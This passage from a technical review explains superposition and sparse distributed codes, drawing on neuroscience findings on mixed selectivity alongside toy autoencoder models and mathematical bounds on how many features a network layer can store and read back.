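This may explain why sources seem to disagree about density. Földiák rates the generalization of dense codes as "good" and that of local codes as "none", and *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* lists a lower capacity for generalization among the disadvantages of sparse coding. Both are right that generalization needs overlap, and denser patterns overlap more. But Földiák and Endres add that randomly chosen patterns don't guarantee sensible generalization, since similar items may not get similar patterns. If the four-neuron code reserved two neurons for color and two for shape, a threshold unit could read any one color, and learning about green would transfer to new green objects. It would also transfer to any color that shares an active neuron with green. Some unwanted transfer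 of this kind is unavoidable when there are as many objects as patterns.

### Selective cells and population readouts

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether to study population codes cell by cell. The extreme example of single-neuron coding is the "grandmother cell", which responds to only one person or object, however it appears. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe writes that recordings from the human medial temporal lobe seem to show that such selective and invariant neurons exist. He also sees a problem in how often experimenters find them. If a cell responded to only one of the many thousands of things a person knows, a short session with a limited set of pictures should almost never include the right one.

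Földiák warns that recordings can overstate or understate how selective cells are. A cell that responds to one picture in a test set may also respond to many that nobody showed. But experimenters tend to move on when they can't find anything that excites a cell, so they would miss the most selective ones. He concludes that the cortex probably uses sparse codes, in which each item activates a small share of the neurons, and that many cells in higher visual areas stand for meaningful things such as faces, hands or complex shapes. He notes that a random code could be just as sparse, but it would reveal only whether an item was present, not what it resembled.

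The case for studying populations is that neurons with vague individual responses can be precise together. Hinton and colleagues worked this out for neurons that each respond to a point anywhere within a zone of radius r. With n such zones scattered over a k-dimensional space,

accuracy ∝ n × r^(k − 1)

where accuracy is the number of different patterns that occur as the point moves a fixed distance. Larger zones have more boundaries for the point to cross. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The method fails if several points fall within the same zone, so it too depends on sparsity. Whether it counts as superposition depends on what one calls a feature. The six coordinates are far fewer than the neurons, but the positions that the code can distinguish may be far more numerous.

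Recordings also support the population approach. In *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*, Rolls, Treves and Tovee analyzed the responses of 14 neurons in a macaque's temporal cortex to 20 images. They argue that the firing rates of even so few neurons are enough to read how this area tells faces apart.

### Mixed selectivity in monkey prefrontal cortex

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, respond to combinations of variables that seem to have no simple description. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for this, according to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity adds up its responses to each variable. With nonlinear mixed selectivity, the response to one variable depends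 on another. Rigotti and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to objects A and D when either came second in a sequence, but only in one of two tasks and only after object C.

The analysis covered 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order through a delay. In recognition blocks, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In recall blocks, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered in the correct order. Four choices for the first object, three remaining choices for the second and two tasks make 24 conditions.

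In one analysis, they added noise to each neuron's responses until its average was the same for both tasks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. This left no neuron with a preference for either task in the usual sense. A decoder reading the whole population could still identify the task well above chance once the monkey had objects to remember, and the same held for the identity of each object.

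They then measured the dimensionality of the population's responses, which is the smallest number of axes needed to locate the average patterns for all conditions. Noise makes this difficult to measure directly, so they inferred it from linear readout. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, ways to label 24 conditions "yes" or "no". They estimated how many of these a linear classifier could reproduce on trials it had not been trained on, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. During the delay after the second object, the dimensionality reached 24, the maximum. Simulated neurons with the same amount of noise that each responded to a single variable gave fewer than eight dimensions, or fewer than 256 readable labelings.

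For populations larger than 237 neurons, Rigotti and colleagues created extra neurons by swapping the object labels in the recorded responses. They checked that the swapping did not add dimensions, but the figures for large populations still depend on the assumption that the cortex contains neurons like the ones they created.

The recall task, which has 12 of the conditions, linked dimensionality to behavior. In the 121 neurons recorded on enough error trials to compare, dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The gap between correct and error trials disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they subtracted the linear part.

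This is a correlation, and whatever disturbed the nonlinear responses may have caused the errors in some other way. Mice show a similar pattern, however. In the navigation task of *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the rewarded direction depended on an XOR of two cues, and cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 percent less information about it on error trials. Nonlinear mixing is also more common in some brain areas than in others. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found it in more neurons in the prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex of macaques.

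### More dimensions without more features

The colored shapes show why nonlinear mixing helps a linear readout. The 16 patterns of the semi-local code span only seven dimensions, although the code has eight neurons, because exactly one color and exactly one shape are always on. Adding a neuron that responds only to green squares adds an eighth dimension, whereas adding one that responds to the sum of "green" and "square" adds none, because the readout can already compute that sum. Nine neurons that each respond to only one pairing of green, red or blue with square, circle or triangle bring the total to 16 dimensions. A threshold unit can then compute all 65,536 divisions instead of 6,902.

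Like the extra neuron that made XOR readable, these nine add no new information and only put existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions, whereas superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues' measurement can't show whether the prefrontal neurons also use superposition, because its maximum is the number of conditions, and 24 conditions are too few to show whether 237 neurons represent more than 237 features.

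High dimensionality can hinder generalization, because if every condition has its own independent direction, what a readout learns about some conditions may not carry over to the rest. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons with pure selectivity and others with mixed selectivity in monkey prefrontal cortex. While the monkeys compared two numbers, the population represented the numbers in detail, along with their order. It then represented the decision, "same" or "different", in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the numbers and that generalized to new pairs.

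### When "superposition" means distribution

The philosopher Tim van Gelder instead argued in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), that superposition is the essence of distribution. By superposition he meant that a system represents several contents over the same space, so that a single state represents many of them at once. According to LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, his later work required different items to use the same resources, either the same units or the same weights, and accepted that this comes in degrees. He rejected the use of many units for one item as the defining property, because a mental image also extends over many units and few people would call it distributed. He also rejected broad, overlapping tuning, because something like it occurs in classical models of reasoning.

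On this definition Olah's contrast disappears, because whatever is truly distributed is superposed. But van Gelder calls contents superposed when they share resources, whereas Olah uses the term when features outnumber dimensions. The rotated layer for French and dogs meets van Gelder's condition, since both features use both neurons, but not Olah's. Olah sets such rotations aside as a trivial kind of distribution. A Hopfield network stores memories as stable patterns of activity. Van Gelder would call these memories superposed because they all share one set of weights, but there are far fewer of them than units. LibreTexts puts the network's capacity at about 0.18N memories for N units.

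LibreTexts objects that sharing resources is too weak a test. Two concepts with a common feature share the unit for that feature, so by this test even the semi-local code would be superposed to some degree, as would many symbolic models that describe concepts by lists of features. Van Gelder's later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, concedes that the essence of distribution might be some other property.

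*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a third sense, taken from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in which the pattern for "A and B" is the sum of the patterns for A and for B. Klindt and colleagues found that this roughly holds in an image network for an elephant and a pink ball. The semi-local code meets this definition exactly, since its pattern for a green square is the pattern for "green" plus the pattern for "square", although it has no more features than neurons. The dense code, Olah's extreme case of superposition, does not meet it.

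## Why does limited width make features overlap?

Thorpe designed the four codes for colored shapes by hand, so they can't show whether training would produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a network small enough to inspect completely. They gave it more features than dimensions and let training determine which features it stored and in which directions.

### The toy model

The data are artificial, so the researchers know exactly what the features are. Each input is a list of d feature values. Independently of the others, each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The features have no meaning, but one can think of the first as "the text is in French" and the second as "the text mentions a dog".

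The network has to pass the d values through a hidden layer of only m dimensions. The hidden pattern h is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis, and the network reconstructs each value from it:

reconstruction of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The same direction wᵢ writes feature i into the hidden layer and reads it back, which makes the network a "tied" autoencoder. The constant bᵢ is called a bias. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize the average of

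loss = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − reconstruction of fᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs.

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were:

| Share of values that are zero | What the trained network stored |
|---|---|
| None | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80 percent | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
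| 90 percent | All five features, with directions that form a pentagon |

Training can therefore give a feature its own dimension, make it share one, or drop it. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share as sparsity increased. Without the ReLU, features never shared dimensions, and the network stored only the most important features, one per dimension, at every level of sparsity.

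The loss explains the difference. For the version without the ReLU, it is roughly

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

where |wᵢ| is the length of wᵢ. The first sum falls when the network stores another feature, and the second rises when that feature's direction overlaps others. In a linear network the second effect always outweighs the first once the dimensions are full. With the ReLU, if only feature i is active, a negative overlap with feature j pushes j's reconstruction below zero, and the ReLU turns it back into the correct answer, zero. Negative interference then costs nothing. A negative bias can remove small positive interference in the same way, although it also lowers the reconstructed values of active features.

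All this depends on features being active one at a time, which is why sparsity matters. If five features are each active independently on 10 percent of inputs, 80 percent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, whereas none do if all five features are always active.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the single neuron described earlier, with French at +1 and dogs at −1. Shi and colleagues work out its errors for two independent yes/no features that are each present with probability p.

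One option is to store only French and always report "no dog". The squared error is then 1 whenever a dog is present, so the expected error, or risk, is p. The other option is to store both features in opposite directions. A ReLU decoder then gets both wrong when they occur together, which happens with probability p², and makes no other errors, so the risk is 2p². For p = 0.05, the risk is 0.05 for the first option and 0.005 for the second.

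By this comparison, sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. But the first option can be improved by having the decoder always guess the dog feature's average, p, instead of zero. The risk then falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

A yes/no feature has variance p(1 − p), so the ReLU decoder recovers each feature with

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.947, which just misses a tolerance of 0.05. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

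A linear decoder does much worse than a ReLU. The neuron's output is the French value minus the dog value, and each feature contributes half of the variance. The best linear prediction of either feature therefore has an R² of exactly 1/2, no matter how sparse the features are. Since a ReLU reads the same feature almost perfectly, a low linear probe score doesn't prove that a layer lacks a feature.

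Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, like those showing when water is ice, liquid or steam. The dimension represented only the more important feature when the features were common, and both when they were rare and similar in importance. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because each solution has its own loss, and the best solution changes abruptly where two losses cross.

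In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without biases and found another outcome. If both features are common and important, both can get a weight of about 0.71 with the same sign. The network then outputs the average of the two values for each feature, so its output doesn't distinguish them.

### Three features in a plane

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two is then −1/2. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value t. The inner products of h with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns these into t, 0 and 0, which are the exact feature values for every t.

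If the first two features are both active with value 1, the inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The decoder identifies the right features but halves their values. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero and h is the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

For yes/no features, this decoder has a risk of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, or about 0.0039 at p = 0.05. Giving one feature its own dimension and storing the other two as an opposite pair has a risk of 0.005, and dropping a feature has a risk of 0.05. Most of the reduction in risk comes from letting features share dimensions, and the particular arrangement makes a smaller difference.

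When Elhage and colleagues represented 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. They also formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and an eight-cornered shape called a square antiprism. These shapes occupied separate subspaces at right angles to each other, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

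Unequal features distort the shapes. Making one of the five features in a pentagon rarer moved the other four toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution left it out and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

### How much overlap is unavoidable?

When d feature directions, each of length 1, share m dimensions and d is greater than m, a short calculation gives the least total overlap they can have.

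1. Put the inner products of all pairs of directions in a d × d table, G. Its diagonal entries are the inner products of each direction with itself, so they are all 1 and add up to d.
2. The diagonal sum of such a table equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and because the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero.
3. If m numbers add up to d, the sum of their squares is smallest when all are equal to d/m. It is therefore at least m × (d/m)² = d²/m.
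4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of all the squared entries of G. The diagonal accounts for d of this, and the overlaps account for the rest.

This gives

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j

For three features in a plane, the minimum sum of squared overlaps over ordered pairs is 1.5. Placing the features 120 degrees apart reaches this minimum, because each of the six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 1/4.

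There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

largest overlap ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of about 0.03 or more, positive or negative. An overlap of 0.03 is small, with the two directions more than 88 degrees apart, but interference from 9,999 other features can add up. On average, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must sum to at least 9. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the decoder reads each one along its own direction, the interference has on average at least nine times the variance of the feature itself.

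A linear decoder with freely chosen weights can do better, but not by much. A bound that Shi and colleagues give for such features implies that the average R² of any linear decoder is at most m/d, which is 0.1 for the 10,000 features and 1/2 for two features in one dimension. This limit doesn't depend on sparsity, so sparsity can't help a linear decoder on average. Sparsity does help a nonlinear decoder, because when only one feature is active, it can add as little as 0.03 of its value to each of the others, which a threshold easily removes.

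The Welch bound also puts no practical limit on the number of features, because for 1,000 dimensions it never exceeds 0.032, however many features there are. If a fixed small overlap is allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But small overlaps between pairs do not ensure that a decoder can recover many features from their sum. The width needed for that depends on the decoder and on how many features are active at once.

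### Dividing dimensions among features

The overlap bound applies to all the features together. To measure how much of a dimension each one gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², summed over all j, including i itself

Capacity ranges from 0 for a feature the network has dropped to 1 for a feature at right angles to all others. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in the 120-degree arrangement has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. Both arrangements reach that limit, since the pair has a total of 2 × 1/2 = 1 in one dimension and the 120-degree arrangement has a total of 3 × 2/3 = 2 in two. If 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions, their average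 capacity can't exceed 0.1.

Features share a limited total capacity. If the first increment of capacity given to a feature reduces the loss more than later increments do, it is best to spread capacity over many features until another increment would help each of them equally. If later increments help more than the first, it is better to give some features a full dimension and drop the rest. Scherlis and colleagues argue that this explains the sharp boundaries in the phase diagrams.

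They then built a toy model in which they could calculate when sharing is best. Its target is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network must approximate the target with fewer neurons than features, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all i ≠ j

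where k is the average fourth power of a feature, known as its kurtosis. The first sum measures how well the network represents each feature and the second measures interference. A large k makes interference cheap by comparison.

The threshold is k = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below it, the most important features get a full dimension each and the network drops the others. Above it, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance exceeds some value λ, gets nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), and shares dimensions if it is in between. The value of λ depends on how many dimensions are available.

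Sparse features have high kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally far from it. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are spread evenly over a range centered on zero, its kurtosis k is 1.8/p. Sharing dimensions becomes worthwhile when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and all features with importance between about 0.06λ and λ share dimensions.

The threshold of 3 applies to this particular loss, and the arrangement of features also differs between the two toy models. The network of Elhage and colleagues often forms many small groups of features, so a suitable rotation would leave each neuron responding to only a few features. In the squaring network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and each neuron mixes many of them under any rotation. Limited width forces features to overlap in both networks, but how badly this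 affects individual neurons depends on the architecture and the task.

### When correlated features help each other

Real features are rarely independent. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. In small experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that training placed features that were always active together at right angles if there was room, placed them side by side if there was less room, and merged them into a single direction if there was less still. It placed features that were never active together in opposite directions.

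In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text instead. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages.

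In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" pointed roughly the same way as "December". When both words occur, interference from "December" correctly raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas". In a passage that lists every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The overlap between these features therefore improves the reconstruction.

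A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles. This is consistent with the limit of m/d, which applies to uncorrelated features. If d features vary in only m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover them all. For example, two features that always have the same value need only one dimension.

Most words did not benefit this much. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder. The network used both correlation and the ReLU to reconstruct some words. In 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better with its context than without it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias usually kept the network from wrongly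 reconstructing it.

The R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5 in real passages and near zero when the word was the only input. The network had therefore stored little about the word itself and was mostly inferring it from related words. If researchers measured recovery only on ordinary text, they could mistake this inference for a stored feature.

Correlation matters more when dimensions are scarce or training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Storing d features separately and filtering out the interference requires directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about d. Storing only the m main ways in which the features vary requires a smaller total, m, which weight decay penalizes less. In the Wikipedia networks, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. Adding weight decay made the clusters clear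 again. Language models usually train with weight decay too, so Prieto and colleagues propose this as an explanation for the clusters and circles other researchers have found in these models.

A regular shape can also appear without superposition. They also trained a network to predict the relative positions of pairs of American cities, using data in which no cities were correlated. The cities formed a map because the network stored two coordinates for each, and its hidden layer had enough room for both coordinates without overlap.

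### When the hidden layer has real neurons

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no nonlinear function, so it resembles a residual stream more than a layer of neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gave it a privileged basis. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons, running each setting 1,000 times and keeping the best result.

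When features were active on at least half of inputs, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active on 20 to 50 percent of inputs, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the other two. At 4 percent or less, each feature was represented by a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so the network stored all ten features and every neuron was polysemantic.

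The experiment's designers point out as a weakness that reconstructing the input does not require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the ReLU is only an obstacle. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases large enough to keep the neurons positive, where ReLU has no effect. A task that needs the ReLU is a better test of whether networks can compute with overlapping features.

### Polysemantic neurons in a layer with enough room

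Neurons can also mix features by accident, even in a layer with more neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and called it incidental polysemanticity.

The simplest case is an autoencoder like the toy model, but with a penalty on the absolute size of the hidden activations. Before training, every feature has a small random weight to every neuron. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all of them by the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows and the others shrink to zero, leaving each feature on the neuron where its initial weight was largest.

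Two features favor the same one of m neurons with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and the weaker one loses its place. If the signs are opposite, which happens half of the time, the ReLU keeps them apart, as it does for French and dogs, and nothing separates them later. With d features there are about d²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

d²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = d²/(4m)

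With 256 features and 256 neurons, the estimate is 64 shared neurons. Even with 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, it is four. The trained networks matched these estimates closely.

The result depends on the training data. Only one feature was active at a time, so two features on the same neuron never caused an error. If they had sometimes been active together, training would have tended to separate them. Unrelated features are also rarely active together in real text, but nobody has measured how often they would have to be for training to separate features that share a neuron by accident.

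Two features in opposite directions along one neuron overlap, and a decoder can recover both, so they meet the strict definition of superposition. But the network had enough dimensions to represent them separately. Finding overlapping directions in a trained model therefore doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused the overlap.

### From toy models to language models

Toy models prove that training can produce superposition, but they can't show how much of it a language model has. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the toy network a "model organism" and describes a setting designed to encourage superposition. Even *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which relies on the idea of superposition, concludes from the toy models only that it occurs "in at least some situations".

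Researchers cannot place a language model on a phase diagram because they do not know how many features it could usefully represent, how often each one is active or how much each one matters to its predictions. A language model also has a different task from the autoencoder, which has to reproduce every feature in its input. The language model only has to keep what helps it predict text.

Elhage and colleagues argue that their toy models are consistent with what researchers see in larger networks. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Those layers detect more specific features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Specific features occur less often, and the toy models produce more polysemantic neurons when features are rarer. But this evidence consists of neuron responses, which could have other causes, such as rotated features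 or accidents of initialization. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that a neuron in a language model may seem to respond to several concepts because the same written word expresses them all, as "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes, which they suspected were partly specific to their toy model. The networks trained on Wikipedia support their doubt, since realistic correlations were enough to produce clusters and circles instead of the regular shapes.

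## How many overlapping features can be read back and computed with?

The toy networks show that training can make features share dimensions, but they don't show how many features a layer of a given width could hold at most. Mathematical bounds can show this limit, which depends on what must be done with the features. Storing them takes the fewest dimensions, reading them back takes more, and computing chosen new features from them takes many more. As before, d is the number of features and m the number of dimensions. At most k features are active on any one input.

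### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Random directions are enough to prove this. Give each direction m entries, each +1/√m or −1/√m by the toss of a coin, so that its length is 1. The inner product of two such directions is an average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the chance of a large overlap:

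chance that |overlap| > μ ≤ 2e^(−mμ²/2)

There are fewer than d²/2 pairs of directions, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is less than d²e^(−mμ²/2). If this number is at most 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ. Solving for m gives

m ≥ 4 ln d / μ²

About 1,380 dimensions can therefore hold one million directions with overlaps of at most 0.2, meaning that every pair is within 12 degrees of a right angle. Doubling the dimensions squares the number of directions, to one trillion.

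The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 generalizes this result. It states that any set of points can be mapped into a space whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, while all distances between them stay nearly the same. Applied to d orthogonal directions, it gives d nearly orthogonal directions in far fewer dimensions.

### Small overlaps add up

The lemma compares directions two at a time, but a population pattern is a sum of several directions. Suppose 20 features are active with value 1, and each overlaps by 0.2 with the direction of some absent feature. A decoder that reads along that direction gets 20 × 0.2 = 4, so the absent feature looks four times as strong as each active feature.

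No decoder can tell two combinations of features apart if they produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the pattern for all three features is the same as the pattern for none. Such collisions are unavoidable if feature values can be any real numbers and the number of dimensions, m, is less than 2k, where k is the largest number of features active at once. Any 2k directions are then linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different lists of at most k feature values with the same pattern. With up to 20 active features, a layer therefore needs at least 40 dimensions for a decoder to recover every combination of values.

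### One linear map for every combination

The simplest decoder is a fixed linear map, which computes each feature value as a weighted sum of the activations. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how wide a layer must be for such a map to recover all d feature values to within ε on every input with at most k active features. They assumed that features are stored as directions and have values between −1 and 1.

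Nearly orthogonal directions give an upper bound on the width needed. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can add up to an error of at most k × ε/k = ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the packing formula gives a sufficient width of 4k² ln d / ε², or about k² ln d ignoring the constant and the tolerance. For a million features with 20 active at once, k² ln d is 400 × 13.8, or roughly 5,500, but the full formula with a tolerance of ε = 0.5 gives about 88,000 dimensions.

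A better arrangement could reduce this only slightly for large k, because Garg and colleagues also proved a lower bound. The proof has four steps:

1. Put the inner product of every reading direction with every feature direction in a d × d table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries are interference.
2. All of these directions lie in m dimensions, so the table has rank at most m. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
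3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, converts this into a minimum number of interfering pairs. There are so many that at least one reading direction picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features.
4. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active, the error exceeds ε.

The required width is therefore at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(d/k). In the example, this is about 1,440, ignoring constant factors. This bound holds if ε is greater than √5 × k^(3/2)/√d, which is 0.2 in the example. Shi and colleagues also require ε to be below 1/2, k to grow no faster than log d, and d to be sufficiently large.

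The argument allows the reading directions to differ from the feature directions, and sometimes they should. The overlap between each reading direction and the other features' directions must be small. Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and reading along (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1 for "happy" and 0 for "cat". Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all feature directions are almost the same and a linear map can still read them. Such codes require long vectors, though. If all vectors have a length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's reading direction must nearly match the feature's direction.

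These results are compatible with the earlier limit on linear decoders, an average R² of at most m/d for uncorrelated features. With 88,000 dimensions and a million features, average R² can't exceed 0.09, yet the linear map gets every value right to within 0.5. R² can be this low because it measures error relative to a feature's variance, which is small for rare features. A yes/no feature that is present on 20 inputs in a million has a variance of only 0.00002. The interference on a typical input is about √(k/m) = 0.015, and its square is 11 times that variance, so R² is poor. A threshold of 0.5 still always gives the right answer about whether the feature is present.

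### Most combinations are easier than the worst

The k² in these bounds comes from combinations in which all the interference has the same sign. In a typical combination, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the total grows like √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, used this to calculate the width for random directions and a set of active features chosen without regard to those directions. Without added noise, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

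m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

For a million features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, this gives about 3,100 dimensions instead of 88,000. Vompa compared a closely related estimate of the failure rate with simulations of up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions. The estimate matched the simulations more closely as failures became rarer.

This guarantee still allows many failures, since a million features have about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20. It also assumes random directions, which trained networks don't have to use. "Christmas" can benefit from its overlap with "December", as in the Wikipedia networks, but Vompa points out that an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" doesn't have this benefit and depends on low interference.

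### Sparse optimization

A nonlinear decoder can use the fact that few features are active. The best-known method, basis pursuit, considers all lists of feature values that would produce the observed pattern and selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimizing this sum tends to set most values to zero.

The triangle of three directions shows how this helps. If features 1 and 2 are active with value 1, the simple ReLU decoder returns half the correct value for each. Because the three directions add up to zero, the lists of feature values that fit the pattern are (1, 1, 0) plus any multiple of (1, 1, 1). If feature values can't be negative, the list with the smallest sum is (1, 1, 0), which is correct. If they can be negative, (0, 0, −1) also fits and has a smaller sum of absolute values, so the method selects the wrong feature.

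Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. One of its results is that basis pursuit exactly recovers every list of at most k active values if sums of up to 2k feature directions have nearly the length they would have with perpendicular directions. Suitable random directions meet this condition at a width of about k log(d/k), which in the example is 20 × ln(50,000), or roughly 220.

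| Guarantee | Width before constants | For d = 1,000,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The directions are nearly orthogonal | log d | 14 |
| Sparse optimization recovers every combination | k log(d/k) | 220 |
| One linear map reads most combinations | k log d | 280 |
| One linear map reads every combination | k² log d is enough | 5,500 |

All logarithms here are natural. Sparse optimization is exact, but the linear maps are only accurate to within a tolerance, so the similar numbers in the second and third rows don't mean the two decoders are equally good.

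Basis pursuit also requires the feature directions. Klindt and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for a trained network, whose feature directions are unknown.

### What the next layer can carry out

A neuron in the next layer can add a constant to its weighted sum and apply a ReLU, but Garg and colleagues proved that this doesn't remove the nearly quadratic dependence on k if the neuron has to detect a yes/no feature in every combination. ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so it can separate inputs that have the feature from those that don't only if the weighted sum already separates them. It can still reduce the average error, as it did in the toy models.

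The next layer also has far fewer neurons than there are features. If it has 5,500 neurons, it can compute only 5,500 weighted sums, too few to extract a million features separately. A network can still use any particular feature in one step without ever extracting all of them, and Garg and colleagues conclude that each layer must do more than extract individual features.

A typical sparse optimization algorithm estimates all the feature values, keeps the largest, works out what part of the pattern they fail to explain, corrects the estimates and repeats. In its standard form it stores an estimate for every feature, which would take a million neurons in the example. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has a unit for every learned feature but goes through only one round. Vompa argues that this subjects it to the limits of linear decoding, and proposes a version with more rounds. Vompa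 also cites a proof that transformers can implement algorithms of this kind, though the proof does not show that trained models do. A language model could therefore in principle pack features more densely than a standard sparse autoencoder can read.

Elhage and colleagues use compressed sensing to put an upper limit on superposition in their toy network. The network's decoder is weaker than those compressed sensing allows, so the network needs at least as much width as compressed sensing does to recover the same features.

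### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

A useful layer also has to compute new features, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two yes/no features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, one per pair.

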